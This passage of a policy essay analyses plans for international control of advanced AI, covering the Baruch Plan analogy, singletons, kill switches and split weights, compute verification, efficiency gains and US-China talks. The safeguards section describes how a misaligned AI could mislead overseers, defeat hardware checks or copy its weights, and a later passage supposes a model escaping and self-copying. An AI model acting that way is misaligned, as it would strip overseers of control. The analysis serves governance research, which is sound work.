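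The veto was just as difficult. Gromyko argued that removing it violated the UN Charter. On December 30 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could expect to lose such votes, so it had a reason to keep its veto. The plan never took effect.

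The 1946 talks might have failed even on better terms. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. So the talks' failure is weak evidence that no rival would ever accept international control. The present also differs from 1946, when nobody feared that an atomic bomb would escape its owner's control and pursue its own goals. A government that feared this about superintelligence might accept unequal terms to prevent it.

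The episode is better evidence about what makes an offer unattractive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Boudreaux and others, who warn that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Forethought's project would do that, at least until the renegotiation. Baruch asked every great power to give up its veto, whereas this plan would let the United States keep one. China's terms on control would be worse than those Stalin refused, though it would also get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty.

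The world eventually adopted the kind of inspections that Lilienthal's group had considered inadequate. Belfield judges the IAEA a success at setting standards and catching violations, but it left the existing nuclear powers with their bombs. A similar agency for AI might leave the two leading countries unrestrained while keeping others from building dangerous systems.

### All the eggs in one basket

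A joint project that worked could become a singleton, the single top authority in the world. Bostrom (2005) wrote in *What is a Singleton?* that such an authority could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. An inspectorate wouldn't be one, because the countries it inspected would still be stronger than it.

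The argument in favor is that only a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order, may be able to solve some coordination problems. When several powers compete, each may have to build dangerous weapons because the others might. One authority could end the race, enforce safety rules everywhere and stop whoever gets superintelligence first from taking everything. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilization would eventually form a singleton, which might be good or bad.

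The main objection is that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". Today, people can flee a badly governed country, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because there would be no independent states outside it. Surveillance and other security technology might also make a bad singleton permanent.

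The disagreement depends on how likely a government is to become tyrannical and how likely it is to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny each year, and that each tyranny has a 5% chance of recovering each year, partly because of outside pressure. In the long run, about a sixth of countries would be tyrannies at any time. A singleton with the same 1% risk but no chance of recovery would have a 63% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny within a century.

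But a divided world that runs a 1% risk of extinction every year also has a 63% chance of extinction within a century. If good safeguards cut a singleton's annual risk of going permanently wrong to 0.2%, its risk over a century falls to 18%. The case for a singleton depends on whether safeguards can make it much less dangerous than the divided world it replaces. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it, which would help people notice mistakes. People would still need a way to make the authority correct those mistakes.

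### Would the safeguards hold?

Votes matter only if the people who control the machines obey them. Forethought proposes two physical safeguards in case the United States decided to keep the AGI for itself. The leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centers, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders.

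Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than one in use. The weights must be in a usable form to run or train a model, so the founders would already have unlocked them for everyday work. Whoever controlled the building could try to copy the weights or disconnect the kill switch. Good hardware might delay this long enough for the other founders to react, but an AI better than any human engineer would be very good at finding ways around that hardware.

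The members would also have to know when to act. Their delegates would get most of their information from the project, and perhaps advice from its AI, so a dishonest director or a misaligned system could mislead them all at once. Forethought's draft would sensibly forbid making the AI loyal to one person or country, but somebody independent has to be able to check that the project follows this rule. Each member would need its own experts with access to the code, weights and training records, which would be hard to reconcile with secrecy as strict as MAGIC's.

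Bombing the data centers is the hardest safeguard to disable from inside because it doesn't depend on anybody's cooperation. But it is also the hardest to use, for the reasons Davidson gave about Plan A. A government may hesitate to damage its own economy, and by the time it acts, the project may have defended its machines or copied its AI elsewhere.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, so a body that its members can still switch off is not yet a singleton. The off switches can help keep it from becoming one, but they can't restrain it afterwards. To stay in control, the members would have to limit what the project builds as well as who votes on it, for example by raising capabilities in small steps and requiring fresh consent from several governments before each step. Once the project had an AI that could defeat every outside check, everyone would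 depend on the goals of that AI and of the people directing it.

An inspectorate avoids this danger because it never has the strongest AI. If its director became corrupt, governments could stop cooperating and would still have their own laboratories and armies. But because governments keep that independence, the inspectorate might be unable to stop the United States or China. A monopoly would be worth its greater risks only if separate projects were likely to cause a catastrophe even under inspection, and if governments could agree on the monopoly's limits before it became powerful enough to ignore them.

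## How long could limits on compute hold, and could they be checked?

Every plan that asks rivals to respect a limit on compute depends on verification, the methods they use to check on one another. Inspectors would have to count chips as they leave the factory, find the ones already sold, get inside the data centers, and work out what the chips are computing. They could do much of the first three jobs with methods that exist or could soon exist. Most of the plans rely on the fourth, which is much harder.

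*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by how close they are to working. It rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it. The ratings are one researcher's reading of work published up to April 2026, so they don't cover any further progress that a chipmaker or an intelligence agency may have made in secret.

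### From the factory to the data center

New chips are the easiest to count. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips at 14 nanometers or better, and satellite images and electricity records can show whether a factory is running. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious trade routes. Nobody yet keeps a register that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard, but Ansari rates such a register as near-term. It would matter a great deal because chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find smuggled ones with a radiation detector.

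After a chip is sold, a nearby server could check roughly where it is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometers away. A few dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already contains secure hardware that could run the check. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, but a version that could withstand serious tampering still requires research.

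This is useful against smugglers, but a government that wanted to hide chips could disconnect them. The inspectors would then know that some chips were missing but not where they were.

Inspectors can already visit data centers without new technology. They can also measure a site's electricity use, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from an undeclared site. But climate simulations also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies them as AI training. Human inspectors also can't watch continuously. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips, aren't feasible yet.

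### What are the chips doing?

An operator can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a banned model within hours. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has recognized AI training 95% of the time, across ten kinds of model. But nobody was disguising their work in those tests, and researchers haven't systematically tested the software against operators who do.

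Companies could also keep records for auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, and says the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its user, chips, model and data, and then separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else. They acknowledge that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

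For a company with a million H100-equivalents, an error of 6% could still hide 60,000 of them. Those could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twenty days at the fairly optimistic efficiency that MIRI assumes in its draft treaty. A cheater might therefore do better to mislabel work in a declared data center than to build a secret one.

The more ambitious mechanisms would build the checks into the chips. In one design, thousands of tiny security blocks each hold an allowance of computation and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody has manufactured either design. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and the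 owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

A developer could also prove how it trained a model by saving snapshots along the way. An inspector would pick a stretch between two snapshots, rerun it on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched the second snapshot. Logs from a sample of the developer's other chips would help show that it hadn't done an undeclared run. Researchers have described how this might work, but they don't yet have a version that is both efficient and provably secure. The H100 chip can already attest to what it is running, but not when many chips work together, as they do in every frontier training run.

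Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the supply chain to stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on them until sometime between 2032 and 2036, which leaves very little room for delay.

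The AI Futures Project is more hopeful because it would install monitoring equipment in data centers without waiting for a new generation of chips. Astral Codex Ten says this equipment could be ready in one to two years. This approach seems more likely to work for an agreement signed this decade, although the government being monitored would have possession of the equipment.

To address that problem, Ansari aims for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive and would leave traces. A back door added during design or manufacturing is a much more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run. Each country would therefore want to inspect how the other's chips are made as well as how they are used.

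### The missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that officials could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia and Huawei together will make about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 1.5% of that output would be about 360,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The untraced 1.5% of the world stock would be larger still, because the stock also includes older chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

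No single government could hide all of that. In the AI Futures scenario, China has 8% of the world's AI compute before the deal and the United States has 80%. If each failed to declare 1.5% of its share of the 24 million H100-equivalents, China would be hiding about 29,000 and the United States about 290,000. Both numbers would be considerably higher by 2029, when the deal begins.

At the efficiency MIRI assumes, 29,000 H100-equivalents in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a covert project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

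Both could be true, because a covert project would have to discover how to build much better models, and that takes a great many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A covert project with 1.5% of a country's compute but as much research talent as all the country's open laboratories would progress at about 15% of their speed. If its researchers were mostly AIs running on the same few chips, it would also have less labor, and it would progress at 1.5% of their speed. The project would therefore need between about seven and sixty-seven years to make a year of ordinary progress. The AI Futures Project did its own modeling, but this rough estimate suggests that a decade is a reasonable figure for a project that has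 to discover everything for itself.

Under Plan A, total research transparency would give the covert project everybody else's methods, so it could spend its chips on training instead of on developing methods of its own. The decade is therefore much safer if published methods improve slowly.

### How fast the limits erode

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. It will need a hundredth of C after ln 100 / ln *g* years.

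Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that *g* is about six. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then need 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, after about 2.6 years. At twofold a year it would take about 6.6 years. The time also depends on how much compute a dangerous capability would need with today's methods, which nobody knows:

| Compute needed today | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, at sixfold a year | At twofold a year | At 1.2-fold a year |
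|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 | 6.6 | 25 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.1 | 13 | 51 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 7.7 | 20 | 76 |

Inspections get harder as fast as the compute needed for a given capability falls. About 3,200 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, drawing about four megawatts before cooling. If the same capability needed one two-hundredth of the compute, 16 H100s could do the job in the same time on about 20 kilowatts. A cluster that small could go undeclared under MIRI's draft. That reduction would take three years if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, and nearly eight if it halved each year.

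Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects that point to be a few decades away. That is plausible if superintelligence belongs near the bottom of the table and efficiency improves slowly, but much too optimistic if models like today's frontier models are already dangerous.

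The lower rows became harder to rely on in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had mostly guessed too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

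According to a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some very capable models, and that since June Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ instead. The change makes sense, but at sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower would last only about fifteen months longer.

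On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter concluded that covert projects must be easier than Plan A assumes, so its pause can't last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. In Nesov's example, if a top model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fair caution against overreacting, but it only supports the limits holding for a year or so.

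The erosion may also be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on the error its models make in predicting text, measured before the later stages of training. Since early 2026, that error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't measure efficiency directly, since a developer can also reduce the error by using more compute.

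*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. If the pace of efficiency gains alone doubled, a sixfold gain each year would become 36-fold, and the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take only 1.3 years.

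There are also reasons to expect a slower rate for anyone working in secret. Efficiency estimates based on benchmarks may be too high, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Davidson (2026) also explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much less in small training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10²⁰ FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient. A covert project with a few hundred chips would therefore miss some of the gains available to a frontier company. A sixfold rate is probably too high for small hidden clusters, but a government would be rash to sign a twenty-year treaty on the assumption that the rate is twofold.

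### What should governments limit?

A fixed cap on training runs loses its effect fastest. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be as good as one that takes about 2 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. To hold capabilities level, governments would have to lower the cap sixfold every year. The cap would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in under three years and would soon restrict ordinary university research.

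Caps are also easy to get around. Ansari describes several ways, including distillation, enlarging a model after the permitted run, and using more compute when the model is in use. A developer could also, in theory, disguise one training run as many smaller jobs. The open model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is equivalent to 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. Startups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections, though it's unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

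A compute cap that covered only the first stage of training would miss large gains in capability from later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Before their later training, the models predicted text almost equally well, but the finished models score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

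While a cap holds, companies still have a strong incentive to improve their methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that these unused improvements could leak, or let a company that broke the limit catch up very quickly. They would still accept a cap, since even a temporary delay gives people time, but they would much prefer one that also slowed research.

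Limiting research compute does more to slow the erosion itself. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and companies' spending is consistent with that view. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli argues that once this growth is taken into account, AI's own work explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had estimated 80%.

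In Tadepalli's model, cutting research compute by 90% would slow software progress to about 35% of its present speed. A sixfold yearly improvement would fall to about 1.9-fold, and a hundredfold gain would take seven years instead of two and a half. If AIs were doing the research on the same chips, the cut would also remove 90% of the research labor. Yearly improvement would then fall to about 1.2-fold, and a hundredfold gain would take twenty-six years. The model's exact exponents are guesswork, but its results are a strong reason to limit experiments as well as the final training run.

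A limit on experiments needs the kind of inspection that is least ready. An auditor would have to tell a forbidden experiment from safety research that uses the same chips and much of the same code. Dean and Larsen would count any work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. This would close a loophole, but it would also restrict some of the safety research that a slowdown is meant to allow.

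A limit on the total number of chips is much easier to check, because inspectors can do most of the work at the factories. It would also restrict experiments and the number of AIs anyone could run. But existing chips would still become more useful. To cancel out a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, governments would have to scrap five sixths of the world's AI chips every year. Scrapping chips would also make hidden ones more important, since 29,000 H100-equivalents add little to a world with tens of millions but would be a major advantage if the world had dismantled its data centers.

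Governments could go further and restrict the ideas themselves, as MIRI proposes, though they couldn't withdraw methods already published. Together with limits on experiments, this might slow the rate from sixfold a year to around twofold or below, but keeping it near 1.2-fold for decades would take very tight control of both chips and people.

### Who needs compute to stay scarce?

Of the possible end states, a halt requires compute to stay scarce for the longest. If a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today must stay out of reach of anyone with 10²⁴ FLOP for twenty years, efficiency can't improve by more than about 26% a year. For fifty years, the limit is just under 10%. If efficiency doubled every year, a twenty-year halt could hold only if the dangerous capability takes about 10³⁰ FLOP today. A halt of a few years is much more realistic, even if limits on research let a fair amount through.

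A world monopoly on large training runs, such as MAGIC, would need compute to stay scarce for everyone outside it, at least until its own systems could protect the world from a rival project. Belfield's chip agreement has a milder version of the problem, because a country could use newer methods to reach older levels of capability on its old chips.

Plan A would let chips become plentiful, as long as their owners declared them. But even if training efficiency only doubled each year from 2029 to 2040, training would end up needing about two thousand times less compute, and two H100s could do in a year what would take 3,200 in 2029. This matters less than it would under a halt, because millions of expert-level AIs could help defend against whatever a hidden pair of chips produced. The plan still works only if, for about a decade, a true breakthrough requires far more compute than anyone can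 hide.

Deterrence by sabotage works only if superintelligence requires data centers large enough to find and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last only some years, which may be achievable, but with every improvement in efficiency, a state can hide a project in more places.

A country that wants a lasting lead needs to limit only its rival's chips. If the rival learns new methods as soon as the leader does, a tenfold shortage of training compute delays it by about fifteen months when those methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, or a little over three years when they cut it twofold. The leader also keeps an advantage for as long as the shortage lasts, because it can run more experiments and more copies of its models. But the shortage only delays when the rival can build any particular dangerous system.

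Resilience, as Kapoor and colleagues describe it, is the only approach that doesn't need compute to be scarce, because it assumes that highly capable models will be widely available.

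## What are governments aiming at, and could the United States and China agree?

Most of the plans that limit compute need the United States and China to accept rules and let each check that the other is following them. Neither government has said what lasting arrangement it wants for advanced AI, so outsiders must infer its aims from its words and actions, which often conflict.

### Washington wants to stay ahead

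The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This goal has no end date and leaves little room for other countries except as customers or allies. The language has barely softened since. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about an interview President Trump gave in Shenzhen in November, appeared on a website that lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI.

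American chip policy only sometimes fits this goal. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. A former National Security Council official, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warned that this was "possibly decisive in the AI race". The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return.

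A more charitable reading draws on AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, which distinguishes the Biden-era aim of making the American advantage in compute as large as possible from the aim of keeping it at a fixed size. Under the second policy, Washington would sell chips only as good as China's own, and offer better ones as China's improved, but it would also have to limit how many it sold. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so that order would provide over twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

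By November 2026, policy was moving the other way. On the 16th, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centers. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He added that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

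At home, the administration has gained some control over developers, though it denies wanting any. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

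The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

None of these measures limits how capable a model may become. They could make a limit easier to enforce later, because the United States would need early access and independent auditors to show China that American companies were complying. But nobody in the administration has proposed using them that way. For now the administration seems to want a lasting lead with fewer accidents, and the size of the lead appears to depend partly on how the trade talks are going.

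### Beijing wants a say, and its own chips

China's government talks much more about institutions. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

A more recent statement is *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published by 求是网, the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. It says that AI must always stay under human control and that there should be safety red lines. But it says that each country should choose its own way of governing AI, and that developing countries should get help with computing power. It also opposes stretching national security to cover AI, which is presumably a complaint about American chip controls.

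This sounds like a multipolar balance in which the United Nations and the new organization would coordinate the rules. It also suggests a slow start on the dangerous parts, because *Qiushi*'s website recommends building trust first on topics that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Limits on frontier training are among the most sensitive topics in AI policy, so under this approach they would come near the end.

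Beijing's other aim is to stop depending on American chips, even though some Chinese companies would like more of them. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, and thought China was probably many years behind. The National Interest said China didn't want the American chips at all. Yet Moonshot expects much slower releases if it loses its overseas compute. If Beijing is discouraging purchases of chips that its developers could use, it is probably planning for a long contest in which independence matters more than the next few models.

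The most surprising Chinese statement came on November 16, when the journal *Qiushi* warned that after an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the *Qiushi* article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

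Chinese companies are also open about their interest in AI that improves itself. Zhipu hopes to make its next model "fully self-training", and the chief AI scientist at Tencent considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". So a Party journal is warning about an outcome that Chinese companies are helping to bring closer. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. If officials think the same way, they might see a treaty to prevent superintelligence as an attempt by the country that is ahead in AI to ban something imaginary.

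A deal could also reduce China's influence abroad. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the Chinese commentator 周 (2026) praises China's top developers for publishing the weights of their models, which users can run for a fraction of what comparable American models cost. Plan A would end this practice for new frontier models.

### Europe wants its own computers

The European Union has a more modest goal, technological sovereignty. After EU leaders met in Dublin, Xinhua reported that the Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion (*EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion to reach that goal.

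That goal means being able to run advanced AI without anyone else's permission. But according to 周, Europe gets 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia and relies heavily on American capital. A gigafactory full of Nvidia chips would give Europeans more control over who uses the computers, but it would not protect them from an American decision to stop selling replacements.

European leaders haven't said what kind of world they want these computers to help create. The plan is compatible with a multipolar balance, with slow development under inspection, or with membership in an American-led alliance. It fits badly only with a halt or a world monopoly.

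### What the presidents have agreed

The first round of AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

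The talks picked up in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) has the Chinese announcement. They held the first session in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

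Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks lets the same negotiators offer concessions on chips and tariffs in return for safety commitments. But it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

The two governments describe the results differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American version of the September deal, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version. For the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, the Americans have mostly relied on remarks by Trump and Bessent, while China published an official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

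| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits of "SI" | To discuss risks and benefits of AI |
| Safety, in Shenzhen | The two countries will "do some joint guardrails" | Xi said they should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |
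| Military AI, in Shenzhen | They agreed that no major operation should start without human involvement | No mention |

The difference over the name could cause trouble if the two countries ever promised to limit "super intelligence", because an American official could mean every chatbot, while a Chinese official might mean only systems that nobody has built. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence in Shenzhen, but according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they didn't discuss a definition.

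The two governments' accounts differ more on military AI. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, but Xinhua has only one sentence on AI, which it reports as Xi's statement rather than a joint agreement. That sentence is broad enough to include weapons, and Beijing may well accept Bessent's version. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the rule would work. Without that explanation, an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten minutes could count as "involved".

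The incident channel is just as vague. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the American fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. On November 17, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. So if a Chinese model escaped from its developer's servers and started copying itself onto American machines, nobody outside the two governments knows whether Beijing would have to report it or how Washington would respond to a report.

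In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent described a more ambitious agenda for the dialogue, which would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. An inspectorate with authority over American companies would almost certainly count as global governance, though a treaty in which two governments inspect each other might not.

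CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That seems right, since secure lines between officials would let a government ask about a suspicious project before sabotaging it. Such lines are also an early step in MIRI's path to a halt. The channel is therefore useful under almost any end state, which is probably why the two countries could agree to start with it.

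### Why neither side slows down alone

Limits on development are much harder to agree on. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) explains that restraint makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs didn't, the United States could lose its strategic advantage, and China would face the same problem if only its labs slowed down.

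A small table shows the problem. Suppose each country gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whether China slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

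Now suppose that the countries agree to slow down and that inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret race, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats on an honest partner can expect

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*,

which is less than 3 whenever *p* is above one third. Inspectors would need to catch only a little more than one cheat in three. That is a lower bar than the two thirds in the earlier model of deterrence by sabotage, mainly because a country that keeps this agreement gets a share of something good.

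Inspections alone don't guarantee cooperation, though. A country that is sure the other will cheat still prefers to race, because it gets 1 that way and only *p* by slowing down. It should slow down only if it thinks the other will comply with a probability above (1 − *p*)/2*p*:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Confidence needed that the other side will comply |
|---|---|
| 33% or less | No amount is enough |
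| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 90% | 6% |

Good inspections can therefore replace most of the trust. But inspectors would probably be much better at finding large data centers than at recognizing forbidden experiments inside them, so an agreement on the number of chips would fall further down this table than an agreement on research.

The result also depends on what each government thinks it would gain by winning. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors must catch more than 78% of cheats. If a government believes that racing alone would probably end in losing control of the AI, it might value that outcome at only 2, and would then rather keep an agreement than cheat, even with no inspectors. *Qiushi*'s warning is worth watching because a change in what officials believe about the danger could help an agreement as much as better inspection equipment.

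### Permanent second place

The model treats the two countries as equals, but an agreement that stopped both where they are would leave the United States somewhat ahead in models and far ahead in chips. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that this rules out many possible deals, because China won't accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, chiefly by restricting its chip supply, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

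Some invented numbers show how such a threat could work. Suppose that Beijing rates its options from 0 to 10:

| China's option | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| Race with its present supply of chips | 5 |
| Sign a deal with equal limits | 4 |
| Race with a much smaller supply | 2 |
| Sign a deal that keeps it second forever | 1 |

On these numbers, China would turn down both deals today, because racing is worth 5 to it. If the United States lowered that value to 2 with a credible threat, China would sign the equal deal but still refuse the unequal one.

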